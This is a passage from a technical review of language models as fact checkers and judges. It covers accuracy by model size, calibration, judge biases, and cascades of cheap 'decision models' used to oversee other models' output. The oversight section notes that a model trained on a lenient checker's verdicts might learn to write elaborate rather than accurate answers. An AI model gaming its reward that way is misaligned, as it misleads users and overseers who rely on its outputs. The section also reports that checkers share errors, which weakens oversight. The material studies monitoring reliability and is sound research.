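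The scoring may also have hidden differences among the better judges. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, six judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with reasoning. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that HellaSwag demands, but the judges were given the correct option. Such similar scores suggest that the program that marked the student answers right or wrong misread about a fifth of them. HellaSwag supplies nearly a third of all the questions, so part of the flattening near 89% may be due to a limit in the test.

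### Factual consistency in summaries

Laddha and colleagues also ran a test closer to fact checking. The same 16 judges read 1,600 news summaries from SummEval with their source articles, and rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency means the summary accurately reflects the article. The judges had no reference rating to copy, and each could write up to 8,192 tokens.

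The smallest models failed at this task. Averaged over the four qualities, the rank correlation with human ratings (where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order) was 0.05 for Qwen3 0.6B and 0.22 for Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 0.43, 0.45 and 0.49 for the three larger models. Qwen3 0.6B had judged 76% of the student answers correctly in the comparison task, so success on that task is weak evidence that a model can check a summary against its source.

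Laddha and colleagues report separate consistency scores only for the eight judges with the best averages. The last column gives agreement (kappa) after dividing the ratings into good (4 or 5) and poor.

| Judge | Parameters | Rank correlation on consistency | Kappa on consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14B | 0.555 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14B | 0.521 | 0.486 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 0.501 | 0.452 |
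| Qwen3 4B | 4B | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14B | 0.486 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8B | 0.478 | 0.408 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 3.8B | 0.402 | 0.413 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 0.342 | 0.244 |

The Qwen3 models show no clear benefit from size between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and the 4-billion-parameter model has the highest kappa in the table. This is surprising because Llama gained 16 points on ClearFacts summaries between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both results could hold if the gains come mainly above 14 billion. However, it is also easier to get a passable score on SummEval, because most of its summaries are factual and many of the older systems that wrote them made obvious errors.

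Reasoning training helped the small Phi-4-mini on consistency but did not help the larger Phi-4. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (2025) tested larger models on SummEval and found that the ordinary versions of Llama 70B and Qwen2.5 32B agreed better with people than their R1 versions did, on average across all four qualities. On consistency, though, the R1 version of Qwen 32B scored 20% higher than the ordinary one. These results and the ClearFacts scores give no reliable rule for whether long reasoning helps mid-sized models check summaries.

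### Reasoning in a one-billion-parameter model

Asking a very small model to reason can make it less accurate. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 1B on LLM-AggreFact. Its balanced accuracy was 55.7% when it answered directly and 51.4%, close to guessing, when prompted to reason step by step. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested how well Llama 1B detected hallucinations in six sets of answers to questions about supplied passages. Its accuracy also fell, from 58.0% without reasoning to 55.4% with it.

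Training can teach a small model to reason usefully. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 24,100 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini, and its balanced accuracy rose to 78.1%, slightly above the 77.4% of MiniCheck 7B. A version trained on the same examples without the reasoning reached only 57.5%.

The 20-point difference probably overstates the value of reasoning. The version without reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 21.7% on SciFact, far below what guessing would achieve, so its output probably had a problem other than poor judgment. ClearCheck was equally accurate with and without written reasoning. The comparison with MiniCheck is also uneven, because Rao and colleagues, unlike MiniCheck's developers, took their training examples from LLM-AggreFact's development set.

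Rao and colleagues sorted the trained model's verdicts into ten groups by the length of the reasoning and found that accuracy was highest in the middle groups. The model accepted too many claims when its reasoning was very short, often because they repeated words from the document, and rejected too many when its reasoning was very long. It also reasoned longer about hard claims, so cutting the reasoning short would not necessarily prevent the wrong rejections.

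Tests of models that judge the quality of answers also find that reasoning helps less as models get larger. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which used images as well as text, reasoning clearly improved judges with 8 billion parameters but did little for those with about 30 billion. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that the possible gain from picking the better of a quick and a reasoned verdict shrank as Qwen3 judges grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.4, a frontier model, caught no more medical errors at its high reasoning setting than at its low one.

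### The cost of examples and reasoning

Worked examples make every prompt longer, and processing them can take as much computation as using a larger model. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested worked examples and reasoning with Qwen3 4B on choosing the better of two answers. Seven examples added 4.5 points of accuracy and multiplied the computation by about eight, while reasoning added 10.5 points and multiplied it by 1.8.

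If the multiplier were the same in fact checking, running Llama 8B with nine examples would take about as much computation as running Llama 70B without them, and Llama 70B would still be more accurate on all four parts of ClearFacts. But the smaller model would need much less memory. Software that processes the shared examples once and reuses the result also avoids most of the extra computation, which makes examples much more worthwhile for someone checking thousands of claims.

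Reasoning can also make a checker less useful when false alarms must be rare. Chegini and colleagues found that it usually raised overall accuracy but lowered the share of hallucinations caught when false alarms were limited to 1% of sound answers. With reasoning, a Llama 8B model fine-tuned for the task caught 83% of hallucinations but also flagged 17% of sound answers. At the 1% limit, it caught 35%. Reasoning did help in some cases at that limit. On a set of questions about Covid-19, it raised the share of hallucinations caught by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 27% to 71%.

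## Error types and confidence in small and large checkers

Larger checkers usually make fewer mistakes, but size is a poor predictor of the kind of mistake a model makes. Both small and large models can accept too many false claims or reject too many true ones, depending on their training and the prompt. Larger models' stated confidence matches their accuracy better, mainly because they are right more often rather than because they express more doubt.

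### Missed errors and false alarms

A *missed error* is an unsupported claim that the checker accepts. A *false alarm* is a supported claim that it rejects. Balanced accuracy depends only on the sum of the two rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate}}{2}$$

Two checkers with opposite faults can therefore have the same balanced accuracy. If checker A misses 30% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones, and checker B misses 10% and wrongly rejects 30%, both score 80%. The table shows the results when each checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported.

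| Checker | Missed errors | False alarms | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 90 | 840 |
| B | 10 | 270 | 640 |

The text is 90% accurate, but the estimate is 84% from A's verdicts and 64% from B's. The size and direction of this bias also depend on how accurate the text is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a judge with A's error rates overstates accuracy when a text is less than 75% accurate and understates it when the text is more than 75% accurate.

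Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgment, separates a checker's ability from its strictness. If H is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags and F is the share of supported claims that it flags, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the two quantities as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the checker tells the two kinds of claim apart. The criterion c measures how much evidence of a problem it needs before it raises an alarm. A and B both have a d′ of 1.81, but A's criterion is +0.38 and B's is −0.38.

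Two real checkers tested by Seo and colleagues, MiniCheck and the version of ClearCheck that started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, differ in much the same way. Their overall scores on ClearFacts were less than two points apart, but their F1 scores for each label imply that MiniCheck missed about 15% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 22% of the supported ones, while ClearCheck missed about 19% and wrongly rejected about 15%. Since the two are the same size, the difference must come from training.

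### The tendency to answer "supported"

Ambiguous claims have no clearly right answer, so how often a checker accepts them shows how strict it is. The next table shows how often models labeled the 159 claims in GrayFacts as supported under each of Seo and colleagues' two prompts. The figures are averages of their results for each kind of ambiguity, weighted by the number of claims.

| Model | Lenient prompt, no examples | Stricter prompt with examples |
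|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 89% | 63% |
| Llama 70B | 87% | 70% |
| Llama 405B | 84% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86% | 75% |
| o3-mini | 82% | 52% |
| o1 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 39% |

Selection for GrayFacts favored claims that models tend to accept, so the rates in the first column are probably higher than they would be on ambiguous claims in general. Comparisons between models and between prompts are more reliable than the rates themselves.

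Size barely changed the models' strictness. Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters lowered Llama's rate by about five points while raising its score on the LLM-AggreFact datasets by 20. Changing the prompt lowered the rate by 26 points for the smallest Llama and 22 for the largest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much stricter than the other closed models, which suggests that its training produced a different threshold.

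A larger model may read a document better, but that does not settle whether, for example, the betting company apologized for its tweet. The model still needs a rule for how much support is enough, so the user has to decide whether such claims should pass and write the prompt or set the threshold accordingly.

Tests on other tasks also show that strong models can be lenient and that examples change how readily models flag errors. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), leading models checked feedback on 366 incorrect student programs. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In *UDHRBench* (2026), models looked for human-rights violations in chatbot answers. Fanar missed at least 14 violations for every false alarm when it had no examples, and about five when it had them. ChatGPT had more false alarms than missed violations.

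Training can change how a model uses information without changing its size. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open models before and after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. When the prompt stated how common AI-written texts were, the models adjusted their answers too little before this training, and most adjusted too much after it.

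Comparing two checkers at their default settings can therefore be misleading. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that the judge with the higher reported sensitivity can be worse overall, and recommends asking every judge for a graded verdict and applying the same cutoff rule to all. A low threshold for flagging errors probably also explains much of Mistral Small 3's high recall on medical errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the Chinese medical texts.

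Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other but does not correct misreading. Seo and colleagues classified the 68 mistakes they confirmed from four strong models. In 47% of them, the model had missed a fine detail of the claim, and in 37% it had misinterpreted the evidence. The rest were over-generalizations and numerical errors.

### Calibration

A checker is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among verdicts given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the average mismatch. It sorts N verdicts into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

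$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose that a checker gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It gives another 40 with 65% confidence and gets 26 (65%) right. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.80 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0.65 - 0.65| = 0.09$$

A checker can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are wrong. For example, a checker that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every verdict has an ECE of zero, but its right and wrong verdicts have the same confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of this problem and adds that ECE depends on the number of bins.

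In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) measured calibration in 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and gave its confidence as a number. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 models.

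| Qwen2.5 model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |

The larger models were much better calibrated because their higher accuracy was closer to their stated confidence. Confidence itself hardly changed with model size, and the median was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests.

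Confidence was also a weak guide to which answers were wrong. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was between 47% and 66%, where random guessing would give 50%. The largest Qwen model did best on this measure. Gemma 3 12B scored only 51%, although it answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly.

Developers can correct overconfidence by fitting a curve that maps a model's stated confidence to its observed accuracy. With 200 labeled questions, Shen cut the expected calibration error of Gemma 3 1B on ARC from 0.687 to 0.030, but the model was still right only about a quarter of the time. The correction doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so it doesn't make mistakes easier to find.

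Training and prompt format affect confidence too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that training six open models to follow instructions made their calibration worse. The models were also up to 26% more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. None of these experiments tested fact checking directly.

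### Willingness to give a verdict

The best-known evidence that small fact checkers are overconfident comes from *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025). The study tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 professional organizations had already rated true or false. The models received no evidence. Eight answered three plain questions about each claim, such as "Is this true?", in the claim's language. All nine also judged every claim with a prompt that described them as professional fact checkers.

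The researchers in this study classified each answer as "true", "false" or "other". They measured confidence by the *certainty rate*, the share of answers that were "true" or "false". "Other" covered expressions of doubt, partial verdicts, statements that the model could not check the claim, and irrelevant answers. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Certainty rate, average of three plain questions | Certainty rate, fact-checker prompt |
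|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 49% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 38% |
| o1-preview | Not tested | 72% |

With the fact-checker prompt, up to 89% of GPT-4o's definite verdicts were right, compared with about 60% of Llama 2 7B's. For every 100 claims, GPT-4o gave about 34 right verdicts and 4 wrong ones, and no verdict on the other 62. Llama 2 7B gave about 53 right verdicts and 35 wrong ones. Its accuracy was barely higher than the 59% a checker would get by answering "false" to every claim.

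The gap was also wide outside English. On Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave a verdict 27% of the time and was right in 81% of those cases. Llama 2 7B gave a verdict 82% of the time and was right in 63% of them.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more confident but less accurate than larger ones. The Llama 2 models fit this pattern, since the 70-billion-parameter version gave fewer verdicts than the two smaller ones with both kinds of prompt. The rest of the evidence is mixed. With plain questions, Mistral 7B did not give verdicts more often than GPT-3.5 or the larger Mixtral. The fact-checker prompt nearly doubled Mistral 7B's verdict rate, a bigger change than any difference between Llama 2 sizes. o1-preview also breaks the pattern, since it gave a verdict on 72% of claims and had 84% accuracy.

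Some of the apparent caution may come from following instructions. The fact-checker prompt told models to answer "true" or "false" only when "absolutely certain". GPT-4o gave few verdicts, as instructed, while Mistral 7B gave one on nearly every claim. Mistral may have been overconfident, or bad at following a long list of instructions.

### The comparison with the Dunning-Kruger effect

Qazi and colleagues compare their results with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate their ability and the most skilled underestimate it. Psychologists test for this by asking people how well they did and comparing the answer with their actual score. The certainty rate includes no such estimate. GPT-4o gives a verdict on 38% of claims and is right on 89% of those. It may be giving verdicts only on the claims it can judge, as a good checker should, so its low certainty rate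 does not show that it underestimates its ability.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) gives stronger evidence for the comparison. It measured six models' perceived and actual performance on programming questions. The weaker models overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's estimates were closer to its results.

But this pattern can arise even if small and large models are equally good at estimating their own accuracy. If every model states about 90% confidence, those with less than 90% accuracy will look overconfident and those with more will look underconfident. Shen's results come close to this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found a related effect, in which models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones. A test that is easy for a large model may be hard for a small one, so a fair comparison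 would match the difficulty for each model. One study described in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) suggests that some difference would remain, because its smaller models were overconfident on both easy and hard tasks.

The warning from Qazi and colleagues holds whatever the cause. An organization that can afford only a small model of this kind would get a verdict on most claims, but more than a third of those verdicts would be wrong. These models are old, though, and newer small ones may do much better.

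### Biases in judges of summaries

Some verdicts depend on features that should not matter. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) separated three such biases: preferences for longer summaries, for summaries in a particular position in the prompt, and for the judge's own writing. Four open models summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and two closed and two open judges chose the better summary from each pair.

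The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons. When the models had to rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, the longer one won 57%. The 74% figure probably overstates the bias toward length, since a longer summary can include more of the article and be better for that reason.

The order of the summaries still affected the judges' choices after this correction. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. The table shows how often each judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times. A judge choosing at random would do so on 50% of pairs.

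| Judge | Parameters | Reversals, article before summaries | Reversals, summaries before article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Undisclosed | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | Undisclosed | 27% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117B | 25% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 53% | 33% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favored the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that position determines the choice when a judge can't detect a clear difference in quality. They found no sign that judges preferred their own writing, but only GPT-OSS both wrote and judged summaries. Its ratings of its own work were within 1.5 points of the other judges' ratings.

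The researchers reduced the contradictions by having judges analyze each summary first and allowing them to call a pair equal. When judges compared summaries on separate qualities, the two changes together cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges then named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, so much of the improvement came from calling pairs equal. With both changes, the typical judge still gave contradictory verdicts in 15% of factual consistency comparisons.

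These tests measure a judge's consistency, not its accuracy. The percentages also do not apply directly to fact checking, because a checker that assesses one claim at a time has no second summary to favor.

The study gives no clear answer about size. The smaller open judge, GPT-OSS, contradicted itself less than the larger one, DeepSeek-V3.1, but GPT-OSS reasons before it answers and DeepSeek-V3.1 did not in these tests. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on another task and found that the more accurate ones were less biased. Swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3 1.7B and 12–15% from MiniMax models. Newer models are not always an improvement. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), irrelevant changes altered 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the median language-model judge of 2026, compared with 8.7 for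 GPT-4o and 11.5 for the median decision model.

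## Using cheaper models to oversee other models' output

Cheap open models can do much of the routine checking of other models' text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) reported that an open model with 27 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at finding unsupported content in RAGTruth, for less than 1% of the cost, but trailed it by ten points on the summaries in that dataset. Passing the verdicts it is unsure of to a stronger model would be affordable, but such cascades mostly save money and add little accuracy, because checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

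### Where checkers are used

A checker can filter a model's answers before users see them, blocking an answer or adding a warning when a claim lacks support. The filter has to be fast, and each false alarm blocks a good answer or adds a needless warning to it. Decision models suit this job because they return only a label and a probability, in a fraction of a second.

Developers also use checkers during training to score a model's outputs, so that it learns to write text that scores well. This requires a huge number of judgments. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, put the cost of GPT-6 Astra at about $12 per 1,000 judgments, or $12,000 per million. Developers pay this again for every new version of the model they are training.

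A checker's weaknesses matter more in training, because the model learns whatever the checker rewards. Li, Miao and colleagues tested whether elaborate writing misleads Jev, a closed decision model from TypeSafe. Jev picked the better of two answers 85.4% of the time when both had the same style, but only 76.6% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborate. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by less than two points. A model trained on Jev's verdicts might therefore learn to write elaborate answers instead of accurate ones.

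The third use is auditing, in which a checker reads a sample of past outputs to estimate how often a system is wrong or to choose items for people to review. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used language models as judges, most often OpenAI's. It argues that medical systems need continuous monitoring rather than a single evaluation before release. Few organizations could afford continuous monitoring with the most expensive models.

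### Decision models against GPT-6 Sol

Liu, Xue and colleagues compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose closed model, on 9,852 items covering five types of error. The table shows the best decision model for each type, with balanced accuracy in percent. The models received a source document only for the third type listed, whose items come from RAGTruth. For the first two types, they had to use what they had learned in training.

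| Type of error | Best decision model | Its score | GPT-6 Sol | Cost compared with GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | Decider | 78.9 | 81.6 | 0.5% |
| Invented or unverifiable claims | GPT-6 Luna | 82.7 | 82.0 | 2.9% |
| Not supported by the supplied text | Decider | 82.7 | 82.7 | 0.8% |
| Contradicts itself | Decider | 73.3 | 77.1 | 0.6% |
| Breaks an instruction | Decider | 71.1 | 78.9 | 0.7% |

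*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that Perplexity made its open model, the Decider, by fine-tuning Qwen3.8 27B and released the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna are closed. Cloudflare's Clef has 27 billion parameters, like the Decider, but the study doesn't specify whether its weights are open. Liquid AI has released an open version of its model d1, but the study used the company's hosted version, whose size is undisclosed.

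The study can't show the effect of size, because only two of the models have a known parameter count. Those two, the Decider and Clef, are the same size but scored 82.7% and 68.2% on RAGTruth, so the difference must come from their training or design.

The Decider ties with GPT-6 Sol on RAGTruth on average, but the results vary widely across subsets of the responses. The next table breaks down the same 2,675 responses by task and then by the model that wrote them.

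| Part of RAGTruth | Responses | Decider | Jev | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 875 | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| Summaries | 900 | 72% | 74% | 82% |
| Descriptions of structured data | 900 | 86% | 82% | 79% |
| *By writer* | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 891 | 54% | 66% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | 1,348 | 85% | 82% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 436 | 85% | 79% | 81% |

On summaries, the two cheap checkers trailed by eight and ten points. Li, Miao and colleagues found almost no gap on 400 summaries from another dataset, HaluEval, where Jev scored 69.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 69.3%. But wrong labels in HaluEval may hide a difference. The researchers reviewed 26 answers on which both Jev and GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label, and in 24 of them the evidence did not support the label.

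The Decider did well on text from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, but little better than guessing on text from the GPT models, which were the strongest writers in the set. The number of errors in each response may explain this. The Decider caught 96% of responses with three or more unsupported passages but only 57% of those with one, while GPT-6 Sol caught 99% and 91% respectively. If better writers make fewer errors per response, a cheap checker could become less useful as the models it oversees improve. The models that wrote the text are all years out of date, so the result needs repeating with current models.

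### When errors are rare

Part of the Decider's weakness is its high threshold for flagging a response. On RAGTruth, it missed 31.5% of the unsupported responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the supported ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Balanced accuracy does not show this difference, which matters a great deal when most claims are sound.

Suppose each checker reads 10,000 claims, 5% of them unsupported, and has the same error rates on single claims as it had on whole responses.

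| Checker | Unsupported claims caught, of 500 | Supported claims flagged, of 9,500 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 343 | 304 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 471 | 2,736 | 15% |

In RAGTruth itself, where 35% of the responses were unsupported, about 92% of the Decider's flags and 64% of GPT-6 Sol's were correct. The checkers' error rates are the same in both cases, but a flag is much less likely to be correct when unsupported responses are rare.

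Replacing the Decider with GPT-6 Sol would catch 128 more errors and raise 2,432 more false alarms, or 19 for each additional error caught. The switch is worthwhile only if missing an error is more than 19 times as bad as handling a false alarm. The Decider's settings suit a filter for a general chatbot, or an audit team that can read only a few hundred claims. GPT-6 Sol's settings suit a first screening of medical advice, where a missed error could harm someone and a second check can clear the false alarms.

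Neither setting is ideal for training, because the Decider would reward nearly a third of the unsupported responses and GPT-6 Sol would penalize more than a quarter of the supported ones.

A user can change these settings by moving the threshold, which is easiest with the Decider. GPT-6 Sol allows less adjustment because it reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts.

For an audit that only needs the overall error rate, a correction can remove the bias from either checker. If m is the miss rate, a the false-alarm rate and f the share of claims flagged, the true share of unsupported claims is

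$$p = \frac{f-a}{1-m-a}$$

The Decider flags 6.47% of the claims in this example and GPT-6 Sol flags 32.07%, but the formula gives 5% for both. The formula requires accurate error rates for each model on the text being checked. If the Decider's false-alarm rate on that text were 4.2% and the auditor assumed 3.2%, the estimate would be 6.5% instead of 5%.

### What a cascade costs

In a *cascade*, one checker decides most claims and passes the rest, usually those with the lowest confidence, to another checker. If the cheap checker costs c₁ per claim, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap one passes on a share s, the average cost per claim is

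$$C = c_1 + s\,c_2$$

On RAGTruth, the Decider cost about 3.4 cents per 1,000 responses and GPT-6 Sol $4.10. If the Decider passed on 20% of the responses, the total would be

$$0.034 + 0.2 \times 4.10 \approx 0.85$$

dollars per 1,000, about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-6 Sol for everything. Halving the Decider's price would save less than two cents, while halving the share it passes on would save 41 cents. The cheap checker's price hardly matters here. It's much more important that the checker's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, so that it can keep most of the claims.

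The formula assumes that the claims passed on cost the same to check as the others, but they may cost more. When Li, Miao and colleagues ran Jev before GPT-6 Astra, the cascade passed on 31% of the items but cost 41% of GPT-6 Astra's fee, probably because the hard items were longer.

A decision model's confidence is useful but far from decisive evidence that its verdict is right. In tests by Liu, Xue and colleagues, a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one 67% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.083 to 0.136 for four of the decision models, and was 0.157 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.187 for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol made 69% of its errors with at least 90% confidence. The comparison is slightly uneven because GPT-6 Sol had to write its own probability estimates, while the decision models return theirs directly.

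### What cascades gain

Liu, Xue and colleagues also built cascades entirely from decision models. For each type of error, they used the three most accurate models, with the best one first. They tried 36 combinations of settings for how many items the first and second models passed to the next model. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The "best settings" column uses the combination that scored highest on the full test set. For the next column, they chose the settings on four-fifths of the items and tested them on the rest.

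| Type of error | Best single decision model | Cascade, best settings | Cascade, settings chosen on other items | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| Invented or unverifiable claims | 82.7 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| Not supported by the supplied text | 82.7 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 82.7 |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Breaks an instruction | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 78.9 |

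The researchers warn that the best-settings scores are optimistic, because they tuned the cascades on the same items they used to test them. With settings chosen on other items, no cascade has a statistically significant lead over GPT-6 Sol. Even the scores with those settings may be slightly too high, since the researchers used all the items to choose the three models and their order. The cautious conclusion is that the cascades matched GPT-6 Sol on the first three types of error, at 1% to 3% of its cost, and did not help much on the other two.

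Li, Miao and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing Jev's confidence threshold before the test. When choosing the better answer in 1,610 pairs, the cascade with GPT-6 Astra was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone. They then ran it on 570 new pairs from harder material, on which Jev alone trailed GPT-6 Astra by 14 points. The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra and saved only a quarter of the fee. Choosing between answers isn't the same as checking a claim, but the result shows that a cascade saves less when the cheaper model is often unsure.

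### Why a second checker may add little

Using two checkers is better than using one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose one checker misses 30% of unsupported claims and another misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 6% of unsupported claims are missed by both. If the first checker also misses everything the second one misses, that figure is 20%, and the first checker adds nothing.

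The same limit applies to a cascade. On the claims passed on, its verdicts are the expensive checker's, so it can differ from that checker only on the claims that the cheap one keeps. If k is the share kept, and A stands for accuracy, Rao and Callison-Burch show that

$$A_{\text{cascade}} - A_{\text{expensive}} = k\left(A_{\text{cheap}}^{\text{kept}} - A_{\text{expensive}}^{\text{kept}}\right)$$

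To beat the expensive checker, the cheap one must therefore be the more accurate of the two on the claims it keeps.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested how often this happens with *rubrics*, lists of criteria for grading a text. In September and October 2026, they had two decision models, Jev and the Decider, and three inexpensive general-purpose models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judge 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion. HealthBench supplied 406 of these, for which physicians had judged whether chatbots' replies about health met criteria on matters such as emergency referrals. The general-purpose models cost at least 16 times as much as either decision model.

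| Judge | Accuracy on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% |
| Jev | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.4% |
| Decider | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% |

When Jev passed its least certain third of the HealthBench items to Gemini, accuracy rose to 81.5%, two points above Gemini alone, for about a third of Gemini's cost. The gain over Gemini came from the 270 items that Jev kept. Only Jev was right on 18 of them and only Gemini on 10, a net gain of eight items out of 406. That could easily be chance, and the researchers had chosen the threshold for passing items to Gemini using the same items. Across all nine sets of texts in the study, no cascade with these inexpensive models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. Taking the majority or median verdict of several judges never significantly improved on the most accurate one.

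Shared errors explain why Jev's cascades gained so little. When tested on Jev's 12 most confident errors on HealthBench, the three general-purpose models repeated its mistake in 32 of 36 cases, compared with about 10 expected if their errors were independent. On the seven sets that use graded scales, they repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors and 86.5% of the Decider's, compared with about half expected by chance. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

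Some of these errors may be doubtful labels, since the human raters had usually disagreed about those items on the graded scales. On HealthBench, however, the physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 items. The Decider's errors there were also less widely shared: 16 of 36 verdicts repeated them, when about nine were expected. Rubric criteria often concern quality rather than fact, so the exact percentages may not apply to fact-checking.

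### Measuring how similar two checkers are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. For yes/no verdicts without probabilities, it reduces to an older formula. If the models' accuracies are A₁ and A₂, independent models would both be right or both be wrong on a share

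$$c_{\text{exp}} = A_1A_2 + (1-A_1)(1-A_2)$$

of the items. If the actual share is c_obs, their similarity is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the models overlap as much as they would by chance, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same items. Correcting for chance matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items.

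Liu, Xue and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.1 between the Decider and GPT-6 Sol on RAGTruth and about 0.6 on text that contradicts itself. A second opinion from GPT-6 Sol should therefore help much more with unsupported content than with contradictions.

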